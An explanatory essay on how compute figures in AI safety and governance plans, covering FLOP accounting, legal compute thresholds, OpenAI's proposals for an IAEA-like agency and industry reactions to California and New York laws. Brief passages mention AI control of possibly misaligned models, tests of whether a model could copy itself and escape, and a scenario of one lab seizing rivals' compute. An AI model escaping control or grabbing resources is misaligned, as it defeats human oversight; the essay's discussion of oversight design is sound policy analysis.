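# The secondary role of computing power in AI developers' and alignment researchers' safety plans

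## What compute is and what jobs a safety plan can give it

Compute is the computing power, supplied by specialised chips, that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. It is one of four main inputs to AI, along with data, algorithms and skilled people, and the only one made in factories. Several proposals for surviving very powerful AI therefore depend on controlling the chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the best-known frontier developers (companies that train models at or near the most capable level), instead focus mainly on making models behave as intended, monitoring them and protecting them from theft. Compute has a smaller role in their plans, though how small depends on which of its several different jobs one considers.

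### Training, running and counting

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Bengio, Clare and colleagues explain in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) that during training, the developer feeds the network examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. The first and most expensive stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar chips. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding good answers. The finished model is essentially a file containing the weights, and anyone with a copy of that file can run the model.

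Running a finished model, called inference, takes far less hardware per copy than training it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) estimates that one copy needs perhaps a few dozen chips. Serving millions of users at once takes many more, and the paper estimates that most of the world's AI compute went to running models. The split can be different at a frontier developer. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports that at least 73 percent of one such company's compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, according to its 2026 accounts. For safety, the important difference is that a big training run is slow and hard to hide, while a stolen copy of the weights can run on hardware that nobody would notice.

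The unit of account is the FLOP (floating-point operation), one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as an addition or a multiplication. Total FLOP measures the size of a training run, and FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip, a distinction that people blur all the time. For language models there is a simple rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, chiefly the weights. Tokens are the words and word fragments that developers split text into. The 6 comes from two passes through the network, as *ScAn-Bench* (2026) explains. The forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token. The backward pass, which computes how each parameter should change, takes about twice as many.

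So training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^26 FLOP, roughly sixteen times as much.

One can also calculate the total from the hardware. In its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, the European Commission (2025) multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed, and the fraction of that peak they achieve in practice. For Nvidia's H100 chip, the Commission assumes a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and 50 percent utilisation. On those figures, a cluster of 20,000 H100s would finish the smaller of the two runs above in about a week and the larger in about four months. By the estimate of Sastry and colleagues, the cluster would draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling.

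The rule of thumb fits dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Many large models instead use only some of their parameters for each token (a design called mixture of experts), and for these *ÜberWeb* (2026) counts only the active ones. A trillion-parameter model that used a tenth of its parameters at a time would need about 10^25 FLOP for the same 17 trillion tokens, not 10^26. Reinforcement learning, the kind of post-training that works through rewards, needs a separate calculation. To the usual training compute, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) adds one forward pass to generate the model's attempts and another to compare them with a reference model. The total is roughly 10 operations per parameter per token, compared with 6 in pre-training.

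The total also depends partly on convention. The European Commission counts the compute used to generate a developer's private synthetic training data, but lets developers leave out failed experiments and safety evaluations. In distillation, where a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one, developers can also leave out the compute used to train the larger model. A distilled model can therefore have much of the larger model's ability while its official FLOP count is a small fraction of the larger model's.

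### Why chips attract regulators

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is easier to control than software, which is why this accounting matters. They name four properties that help governments use compute to regulate AI: it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and its supply chain is concentrated. They rated the other inputs to AI, and the finished model, on the same scale.

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
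|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Compute is detectable mostly because it is bulky. The data centres that house AI supercomputers can cover several football fields, and they need cooling, permits and a large power connection. Compute is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and that two parties can't use the same computing power at the same moment. Neither is true of a published algorithm, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. Inspectors can quantify compute by counting chips and looking up their speed, but they have no comparable way to measure a research team's talent.

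The supply chain is the most striking of the four, because a government that can influence two or three firms can influence nearly all frontier training. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Nvidia, which designs the chips, held over 90 percent of the market for data-centre GPUs when Sastry and colleagues wrote in early 2024.

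The same authors acknowledge that a satellite can find a data centre but can't show what is running inside it, and that a determined state might build underground. They also note that training compute is only a rough proxy for what a model can do, and that some specialised models are dangerous at small scale. Bengio and colleagues add that distillation and methods for spreading training over several sites have made many projects less dependent on large, centralised computing infrastructure.

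Algorithms also improve steadily. If a new method halves the FLOP needed to reach a given ability, a run of 10^25 FLOP achieves what previously took 2 × 10^25. Analysts call training compute adjusted in this way "effective compute". Models under a fixed legal limit in raw FLOP become more capable as algorithms improve, so someone has to keep lowering the limit.

### Five jobs for compute

Compute can trigger duties through a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule or an oversight duty applies. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge. That threshold falls between the two worked examples above. In the United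 States, an executive order of October 2023 set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP and required developers above it to notify the government and share safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. OpenAI proposed an international agency in 2023 with a threshold of this general kind.

A trigger does not itself prohibit anything. It is attractive because a developer can estimate FLOP before the model exists. The main alternative is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which more safeguards become necessary, and a developer needs a model to test before it can tell whether that level has been reached.

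The same number becomes a compute cap when nobody may exceed it. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is an early draft of one, and Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, wants hard caps on both the training and the operation of AI models, backed by law and by security features inside the chips. A trigger can work tolerably well if developers calculate and report their compute honestly, but a cap fails if one capable country or company ignores it. A cap therefore depends on all four properties of compute and on international enforcement.

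Governments can also deny compute to rivals through export controls, which limit the sale or supply of goods to other countries. In October 2022 the United States prohibited the sale to Chinese organisations of the chips most relevant to AI and of advanced equipment for making them. Such controls don't limit what American companies train, but they can give those companies a lead, which helps safety only if they use it to work on safety.

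A developer can also reserve some of its own compute for safety work. Gan describes a company dividing one stock of chips among research on stronger models, research on safer ones, and paying customers. A company can choose to reserve compute for safety on its own, without a treaty or customs enforcement. Outsiders will struggle to check that it has done so, though, because safety research is hard to tell apart from capability research and sometimes advances it.

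Finally, compute can provide an emergency stop. Most developers rent at least some of their chips from cloud companies, and Sastry and colleagues point out that regulators could work with those companies to shut down an offending system immediately. They also discuss chips that an authority could restrict remotely. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) is a recent example of engineering work on such hardware. An emergency stop is a fallback, which a plan relies on to stop or slow AI development if its main protection fails. It works only if someone installed it beforehand and the dangerous model is running on chips it can reach.

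### When compute is secondary

Plans that give compute a smaller part prioritize alignment and AI control. Alignment means making an AI system reliably act as its developers or users intend. AI control means safeguards that limit harm even if the model is not aligned, such as monitoring its actions and restricting what it can reach. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "control" slightly differently, to mean any monitoring of a finished system with intervention where needed, whether or not anyone suspects the system of bad intent. An alignment-first plan relies mainly on alignment, control and security work, and restricts compute only as a supporting measure or not at all.

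We can use a removal test to tell whether compute is secondary in a plan. We take out the compute measure and check whether the plan's main safety claim, its central reason to think that disaster will not happen, still stands. Counting mentions wouldn't tell us, since nearly every plan mentions compute somewhere.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, claim that a coalition led by the United States and China could delay AI far smarter than humans by prohibiting training runs above 10^24 FLOP, monitoring those above 10^22, tracking chips and restricting dangerous research. Without the compute measures, the claim would no longer hold, because any developer could scale up methods it already has despite the research restrictions.

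*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan, relies on two lines of defence against misaligned AI: training that aims to produce an aligned model, and monitoring and access control in case that training fails. Neither is a limit on compute, so applying the removal test doesn't change the strength of the plan's safety claim.

The test concerns how a plan hangs together. A plan can treat compute as secondary and be badly wrong to do so.

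The test can also be applied to each measure separately, and the same measure may be secondary in one plan but not in another. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP is secondary if tests of dangerous capabilities would trigger the same duties without it, but if nothing else would trigger them, the whole arrangement depends on the threshold. An emergency switch is harder to judge, because removing it makes no difference unless alignment fails, in which case it may change the whole outcome.

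Compute reserved for safety research is the hardest use to classify. A company's claim that its researchers will solve alignment in time is weaker if they never receive the chips they need, but reserving those chips does not by itself limit anyone's training runs. An alignment-first plan can therefore depend heavily on compute for research while treating restrictions on compute as dispensable.

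## Compute as a trigger for international oversight

In May 2023, three OpenAI founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published the best-known proposal to use compute as a trigger for international oversight, *Governance of superintelligence*. They used "superintelligence" to mean AI far more capable than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI uses to mean AI generally smarter than humans. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They wanted an international agency to oversee such systems, and they mentioned compute twice.

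### What OpenAI proposed in 2023

The founders first proposed coordination among the leading developers and suggested two ways to do it. Governments could set up a joint project that many existing efforts would join, or developers could agree to limit how fast AI capability at the frontier grows each year, with a new international organisation backing the agreement. The founders didn't specify the limit or a unit for measuring it.

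*Planning for AGI and beyond*, which OpenAI published three months earlier, in February 2023, suggested that the most advanced efforts might at some point agree to limit the growth of the compute they use for new models. It also called for major governments to have insight into training runs above a certain scale. A limit on compute growth is easy to state. For example, a developer whose last model took 10^26 FLOP might use at most 2 × 10^26 for the next. But better algorithms would still let capability grow faster than compute. By May, the proposed limit applied to capability itself. That avoids the problem, but it requires a scale on which one model can be, say, 30 percent more capable than another, and OpenAI's founders didn't offer one.

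Their second proposal was an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The new agency would have authority over any effort "above a certain capability (or resources like compute) threshold". It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether systems meet safety standards, restrict how widely developers deploy them, and set security levels. The founders expected companies to adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily first, and individual countries to implement it after that. The agency would deal only with existential risk, leaving questions such as what an AI may say to each country.

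In that phrase, capability comes first, and compute follows in brackets as one example of a resource that could take its place. The founders wrote a little later that tracking compute and energy use could go a long way and gave them some hope that the agency was workable. Compute is therefore both a possible trigger for oversight and a means of monitoring, and the removal test gives a different answer for each role. The agency could still use capability as its trigger, but without compute tracking the founders would lose the only practical means they named for finding out who was near the threshold.

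They also wanted companies and open-source projects to be able to build models below "a significant capability threshold" without licences or audits. Because they mentioned only capability here, a huge training run that produced a mediocre model would be exempt, though a compute threshold would have covered it. Their remaining proposal was to develop the technical means of making superintelligence safe, which they called an open research question. They did not propose a ban, and argued that stopping superintelligence would take something like global surveillance.

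Altman had explained his preference for a capability threshold six days earlier, on 16 May 2023, when he testified to a subcommittee of the US Senate. He proposed a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could take the licence away. He also wanted independent audits and safety tests, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape onto other computers. He told the senators that it would be easiest to set the threshold as an amount of compute, but that the figure might have to come down as algorithms improved. He preferred to define the threshold by what a model can do, which he thought was harder but more accurate.

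### How the nuclear agency works

The IAEA, founded in 1957, helps countries use nuclear technology for power, medicine and farming, and checks that they don't use it to make weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons accept checks, called safeguards, on all their nuclear material. Each country declares its material and facilities and keeps records of the material. Inspectors then visit to count and weigh items, take samples, and install seals and cameras.

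Most of this is stocktaking. For each facility and period, inspectors calculate:

unaccounted material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If the result is larger than measurement error can explain, inspectors ask where the material went. They judge how serious the discrepancy is by comparing it with what the agency calls a significant quantity, roughly the amount from which a country could make one bomb. This is 8 kilograms for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium, it is an amount containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. For low-enriched uranium, the figure is 75 kilograms of uranium-235, since a country would have to enrich the material further to use it in a weapon. Inspectors also aim to detect losses sooner when the material is closer to being usable in a weapon. The goal for a missing significant quantity is about a month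 for separated plutonium and about a year for low-enriched uranium.

The IAEA cannot punish a country itself, but its 35-member board of governors can report one to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. The agency reported North Korea in 1993, and North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006. It reported Iran in 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions that December. Inspectors also failed to discover the extent of Iraq's secret weapons programme, which ran alongside its declared facilities, until after the Gulf War of 1991. The agency responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that gives inspectors wider access, including to undeclared sites, in countries that accept it.

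### Does the analogy hold?

The AI equivalent of uranium is not obvious. Chips are the natural candidate, because inspectors can count them and the stocktaking formula works for them unchanged. But chips are closer to centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, than to uranium itself, because they can produce the dangerous thing repeatedly.

A FLOP threshold is based on the number of operations chips perform, and those operations leave no physical material for inspectors to measure. Suppose inspectors find the cluster of 20,000 H100 chips from the earlier example. At 50 percent utilisation, it can perform about 3 × 10^26 operations in a year, which could be used for three training runs of 10^26 FLOP or for answering customers' questions all year. Inspectors can use the number of chips to work out an upper limit on what the owner could have trained, but they need records of what the chips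 did to learn anything more.

Finished model weights are the closest equivalent to bomb-grade material, but the formula does not work for them. Unlike plutonium, weights can be copied, so a developer can have a second file without any receipt to account for it.

Nuclear inspectors also have the advantage that enrichment is a physical property they can measure with instruments. Reactor fuel typically contains 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, while weapons material contains around 90 percent. But a rack of chips training a dangerous model looks much like a rack training a harmless one from the outside.

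A FLOP threshold has to keep falling as algorithms improve, whereas the IAEA has used its figure of 8 kilograms for decades because the physics of plutonium doesn't change. If the FLOP needed for a given ability halved every year, an agency that began with a threshold of 10^26 would have to lower it to about 3 × 10^24 after five years. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) estimates a much steeper 40-fold yearly fall in the cost of a given level of intelligence, though this doesn't translate directly into a threshold because it measures cost rather than training FLOP. If a treaty's threshold needed revising every year, governments could quarrel over each revision.

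The significant quantity also serves a different purpose from OpenAI's threshold. Countries declare nuclear material in amounts far below 8 kilograms, and inspectors use the figure to judge how much missing material would be alarming. The agency would have no authority over anything below OpenAI's threshold. A closer copy of the IAEA would ask for declarations from every large data centre and save close inspection for the biggest runs. The IAEA does have a rough equivalent of OpenAI's exemption, a protocol that suspends most routine checks for countries with very little nuclear material.

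The IAEA employs its own inspectors, who can verify a stock of plutonium without learning how to design a bomb. Inspectors of AI systems would need access to models and perhaps to training code, which are developers' most valuable secrets. Chip counts and electricity use reveal far less, which is an argument for tracking compute, though not one that OpenAI made in 2023.

OpenAI's founders did not describe what would happen after a violation. North Korea carried out its first nuclear test thirteen years after the International Atomic Energy Agency first reported it for a violation, so even a long warning did not prevent the test. A developer can complete a training run in weeks or months, which would leave an AI agency much less time to act. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also doesn't require the five states it recognises as nuclear powers to accept safeguards, and those five, which include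 the United States and China, hold vetoes on the Security Council. An AI agency on the same model would have the least power over the countries where the leading developers work.

The agency could still be useful despite these problems. The comparison works best for tracking hardware, the part of the proposal that received the least attention, and worst for inspecting the models themselves.

### What other lab leaders wanted

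Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and former head of Google DeepMind, has long favoured a different approach, partly modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory where countries share the cost of machines that none of them would build alone. In October 2023 he told the *Guardian* that the world should start with something like the UN's climate science panel, move on to a CERN for AI safety research, and perhaps one day have an equivalent of the IAEA to audit systems. By 2025 he was advocating a CERN for AGI itself, together with an IAEA-like body to monitor unsafe projects.

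Members of a CERN-like project would pool their chips. The project would need no compute threshold to trigger oversight of its own work, because every large training run would already be under common management. But it would make the world safer only if outsiders weren't training comparable models with less care, so Hassabis had good reason to want inspectors as well. Compute tracking would help those inspectors look for outside projects.

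Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis and was running the start-up Inflection AI in 2023, wanted to use compute more forcefully. He told the *Financial Times* that September that the United States should require buyers of Nvidia's chips to agree to at least the voluntary safety commitments that leading developers had made to the White House. His proposal set no compute threshold and relied instead on buyers accepting the rules to get the chips.

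Anthropic has put more emphasis on the power to halt development. In June 2026 the Anthropic Institute, the company's in-house research group on AI and society, argued for having the option to slow or pause. This would take preparation, since each developer would want to know that the others had slowed too. *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”*, an article by Long Yue on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes a draft bill that Anthropic later sent to members of Congress. The bill would let the US Commerce Department halt the training or use of a model that might cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Developers would also undergo at least two independent safety assessments a year. The trigger for a halt is possible harm rather than compute, and the power belongs to one national government.

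### OpenAI's position by 2026

OpenAI continued to support international coordination after 2023, but no longer used compute as the trigger. In November 2025 it said that ordinary policy would be enough if AI developed like earlier technologies, but that if superintelligence arrived at unprecedented speed, developers would probably have to work closely with the executive branches of several countries and with bodies such as their AI safety institutes, the government organisations that test advanced models. OpenAI wanted oversight to match capabilities and gave no compute threshold.

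The most detailed text is OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for American law published on 2 June. It calls for periodic independent assessments for developers above "specified capability thresholds". It also calls for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, to evaluate the most capable models before release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. CAISI would recommend safeguards but could not block a release, whereas the agency proposed in 2023 would have been able to restrict deployment.

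Under the blueprint, CAISI would get access to classified computing systems on which to run its tests, and the government would strengthen export controls to protect America's lead in chips, which OpenAI calls "a frontier safety strategy". The blueprint doesn't use compute to determine who comes under oversight.

The idea of an international body came up again six days later. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote that there should ultimately be one to coordinate the leading AI efforts. (Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist.) They wanted it to make coordinated action possible, "including slowing frontier development when needed", so that safety and alignment could keep pace. They did not mention pausing development or give compute any role.

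In July Altman proposed a US-led forum in the *Financial Times*. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), the forum would set standards, analyse capabilities and risks, and give countries and companies that follow the rules access to the technology. This offer of access resembles the other half of the IAEA's bargain, in which countries that accept safeguards get help with civilian nuclear power. It also resembles Suleyman's scheme, except that the incentive is access to AI models instead of chips.

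OpenAI's language about stopping became stronger in September. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Chris Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, called for international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop". He also wanted mandatory national regulation, based on capability, for "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" with the most capable systems. The word "well-resourced" is almost all that remains of the bracketed phrase from 2023, and it describes the companies Lehane has in mind without setting a test.

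On 21 September OpenAI published OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which concentrates on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems helping to build their more capable successors. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, reports that the United States would lead the work through CAISI and a network of safety institutes in other countries. The standards would apply to frontier models, as measured by capability benchmarks. They would cover three things:

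- how to measure progress towards self-improvement, including how much autonomous research happens inside a company
- which automated research processes should trigger immediate human review
- how to classify, track and report incidents

This plan still has a trigger, but it is a kind of research activity, and its consequences are milder than in 2023. OpenAI wrote that the standards would not be licences or approval requirements, and that national governments would decide whether to put them into law. The proposal suited that week's diplomacy. Curi (2026) reports in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track* that American and Chinese officials had just discussed notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security, which they could do without agreeing on any limit.

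Altman took the proposal to the UN Security Council on 23 September. He said companies should not train models unless they can make a strong case that the models will stay under human control (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). He asked for common standards for testing capabilities, assessing risks and keeping human oversight, so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the same meeting that his company would slow down as much as necessary. He had recently published his own plan for pacing AI development.

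There are reasons to discount these promises. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that both companies had released new models in the week since their first calls to "pace the frontier". President Trump had told the UN a day earlier that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI. OpenAI was asking for the United States to lead an international effort that its president had just ruled out, at least in any binding form. That may help explain why OpenAI asked for standards rather than an agency with powers, though the June blueprint was already cautious.

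In private, Altman seems to prefer the stronger version. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reports that in mid-October he told employees about three proposals the industry has discussed for developing AI safely. The fuller details are second-hand. In Long's account, Altman leaned towards the first, an international body like the IAEA that would enforce safety standards. The second, which he called the "Demis plan" after Hassabis, is to merge the main labs or their output. In the third, which he called the "Eliezer plan", one developer achieves recursive self-improvement before anyone else and uses the resulting economic power to take away its rivals' compute, or "melt everyone else's GPUs". Altman said he included the third for completeness, and The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026) quotes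 him calling it "terrible".

The name is a little unfair to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI safety theorist. He has used destroying the world's GPUs as an example of a drastic act that might prevent disaster, but the policy he proposed in *Time* magazine in March 2023 was an international ceiling on training compute that governments would lower as algorithms improved. This state-backed cap wasn't among the options that Altman reportedly described. Of those options, compute matters most in the one Altman rejects, in which a private company would seize it.

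According to Long, Altman told staff that OpenAI has to decide within the next year which path to promote. He conceded that both the international body and the merger need coordination on a scale that companies and governments have not managed, and added that OpenAI could not give ground to competitors in the meantime. A smaller scheme is further along. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that the three companies are exploring a self-regulatory body modelled on the one that oversees American brokers. They plan to launch it by early 2027, with independent evaluators working inside each developer, but they disagree about whether it should run its own tests.

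*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (ai-today.org, 2026) reports that by December OpenAI was also proposing limits on capability, judged partly by log-perplexity, a model's average error in predicting text. The yearly limit of 2023 had no unit of measurement, and this would give it one other than compute.

These replacements are better at triggering oversight than at finding people who avoid it, because capability tests and embedded evaluators both depend on the developer's cooperation. For American companies in 2026, it is reasonable to reply that only a few laboratories matter and that governments know where they are. OpenAI's blueprint would also add whistleblower protections and outside assessment of highly capable models that companies use only internally. The reply is less convincing abroad, and Lehane himself expects models from around the world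 to approach today's frontier. An international body that relied on declarations could miss undeclared projects, as the IAEA did in Iraq before 1991. The only practical way OpenAI has named so far to look for such projects is to track compute and energy.

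## What developers have said about compute thresholds in law

National and state laws have relied on compute more consistently than OpenAI's plans for an international agency have. A legal compute threshold determines which developers must report to the government, run safety tests or publish documents. None of the laws below caps anyone's compute. American lawmakers have mostly used the same figure since 2023. The leading developers have rarely objected to that figure, but they have fought over the requirements for companies above it.

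### Five thresholds

| Measure | Compute test | Test of cost or size | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order (2023) | Over 10^26 FLOP | None | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Over 10^25 FLOP | None | In force |
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | Over 10^26 FLOP | Training cost over $100 million | Governor Newsom vetoed it |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Over 10^26 FLOP | Revenue over $500 million, for the heavier duties | In force |
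| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Over 10^26 FLOP | Revenue of $500 million, for the heavier duties | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The executive order also set a much lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, and it covered computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second. Its nearest successor, a June 2026 order, is voluntary. According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, companies may hand over models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release.

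The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is a tenth of the American one, and exceeding it only creates a presumption that a model poses systemic risk. A developer can argue that its model poses no such risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing one, for instance because of its abilities or number of users. Developers of models with systemic risk must notify the Commission, test the models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026.

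SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, attached the heaviest duties to its threshold. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) analyses the June version, which covered a newly trained model only if it exceeded both 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in computing costs. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the FLOP figure, but only the legislature could have changed the dollar figure. Before training a covered model, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause mass casualties or comparable harm, and from 2028 it would have needed a certificate from an outside auditor. The bill prohibited release only where the risk of such harm was unreasonable, and the committee stressed that the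 bill did not ban AI above a compute threshold.

Newsom vetoed that bill in September 2024 and signed Wiener's lighter successor, SB 53, a year later. SB 53 uses a compute test to define frontier developers and a revenue test to identify the large ones. In July 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection set the revenue threshold at $100 million to spare start-ups, and the final law raised it to $500 million. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that every frontier developer must publish a report online covering a model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, whereas the EU has developers report directly to regulators. Only large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and disclose the results of their risk assessments. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier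 Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), SB 53's official name, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

New York adopted nearly the same rule, but only after amending its law. The RAISE Act as first signed defined a large developer by its total spending on compute, with a threshold of $100 million, according to an article on the legal site JD Supra. It also covered models distilled from a larger one if the distillation used more than $5 million of compute. An amendment then replaced the spending test with California's revenue test and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements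 for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the law does not cover companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models.

### A model of 8 × 10^25 FLOP

Suppose a company trained its largest model, which has one trillion parameters, on about 13 trillion tokens, using 8 × 10^25 FLOP. This would take the earlier cluster of 20,000 H100 chips about three months, or 45 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2.50 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $112 million.

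The model's compute is eight times the EU threshold, so the company must meet the full set of duties unless it can persuade the Commission that they should not apply.

In the United States, the same company would have had nothing to report under the 2023 order. Its model falls 20 percent short of 10^26 FLOP, and its cluster, with a peak of about 2 × 10^19 operations per second, is also too small. SB 1047 would not have covered the model either. The training run costs enough to meet the bill's $100 million threshold, but the model also had to exceed 10^26 FLOP. The bill would have covered the model if the company had instead used those 8 × 10^25 FLOP to fine-tune (further train) a model that was already covered, because the June version set a separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP for fine-tuning.

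SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't cover the model either, even if the company earns $20 billion a year, because revenue matters only once a developer has crossed 10^26 FLOP. But SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. If the company spends another 3 × 10^25 FLOP on reinforcement learning, the model reaches 1.1 × 10^26 and becomes a frontier model without a new pre-training run. The RAISE Act's original text would also have covered the model if it had been distilled from a larger frontier model, because it cost far more than $5 million. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the amended definition refers only to 10^26 FLOP.

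A model that must go through the EU's full procedure can fall outside California's and New York's laws, and this gap matters more as algorithms improve.

### What the companies objected to

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 without criticising its threshold. In a letter to Wiener on 21 August 2024, OpenAI (2024) argued that risks such as biological and nuclear weapons were national security matters that federal agencies had the expertise to handle, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive companies out of California. It also praised the 2023 executive order, which used the same threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision of his bill, as Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reports. The blog post *SB 1047 Final Takes and Also AB 3211* asked whether OpenAI would support an otherwise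 identical federal law. Wiener's reply is slightly too strong, since OpenAI did object to giving enforcement to the state's attorney general and a new state board. But that objection concerns who would enforce the duties, and it would apply to a threshold of any size.

In July 2024, Anthropic declined to support the bill as it stood, but accepted 10^26 FLOP and $100 million as the initial thresholds for coverage (Anthropic, 2024). It mainly objected to what it called "pre-harm enforcement", the state's power to sue a developer over an inadequate safety plan before anything had gone wrong. Anthropic thought AI safety was too young a field for officials to know which precautions worked. It proposed that companies write and publish their own plans, and that courts consider the quality of a company's plan if a catastrophe happened. It also wanted to drop the new state agency, the Frontier Model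 Division, and to give companies 15 days instead of 72 hours to report an incident.

Anthropic's only request about the threshold itself was that a state agency be able to raise it, so that the law would cover fewer models as people learned more about the risks. It did not ask for the agency to be able to lower it. This omission is strange because Anthropic expected dangerous capabilities within one to three years, and a threshold that can only rise will not cover dangerous models that need less compute.

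Legislators adopted many of the amendments, and on 21 August Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain. Anthropic (2024) acknowledged the long debate about the thresholds but was satisfied that they would cover large developers and mostly exclude small ones. It still worried about audits and about court orders issued before any harm had occurred.

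Google and Meta were more hostile. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) quotes Google's warning that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. Meta, which released its Llama models for anyone to download, feared that developers would stop sharing models if they could be held responsible for what other people did with them. According to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, Meta also complained in a letter to Wiener that he was creating "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", because nobody had agreed on the safety tests the bill required. These objections concern testing and liability. Meta's point about missing tests was fair in 2024, and changing the FLOP threshold would not have addressed it.

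The debate in Europe was similar. Developers can meet the AI Act's duties by following a Code of Practice, whose safety chapter applies to models with systemic risk. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it in 2025. Google also signed but warned that the Act and the code could slow Europe's development of AI. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. None of the four made the threshold of 10^25 FLOP its central complaint, even though it covers many more models than the American threshold.

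SB 53 divided the industry less. In September 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed Anthropic as a supporter. It listed the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body whose members include Google and Meta, as opposed unless legislators amended the bill. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the EU's code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. That would have kept the compute threshold but replaced the state's duties with those in the code or agreement. After Newsom signed the law, Meta called it a positive step.

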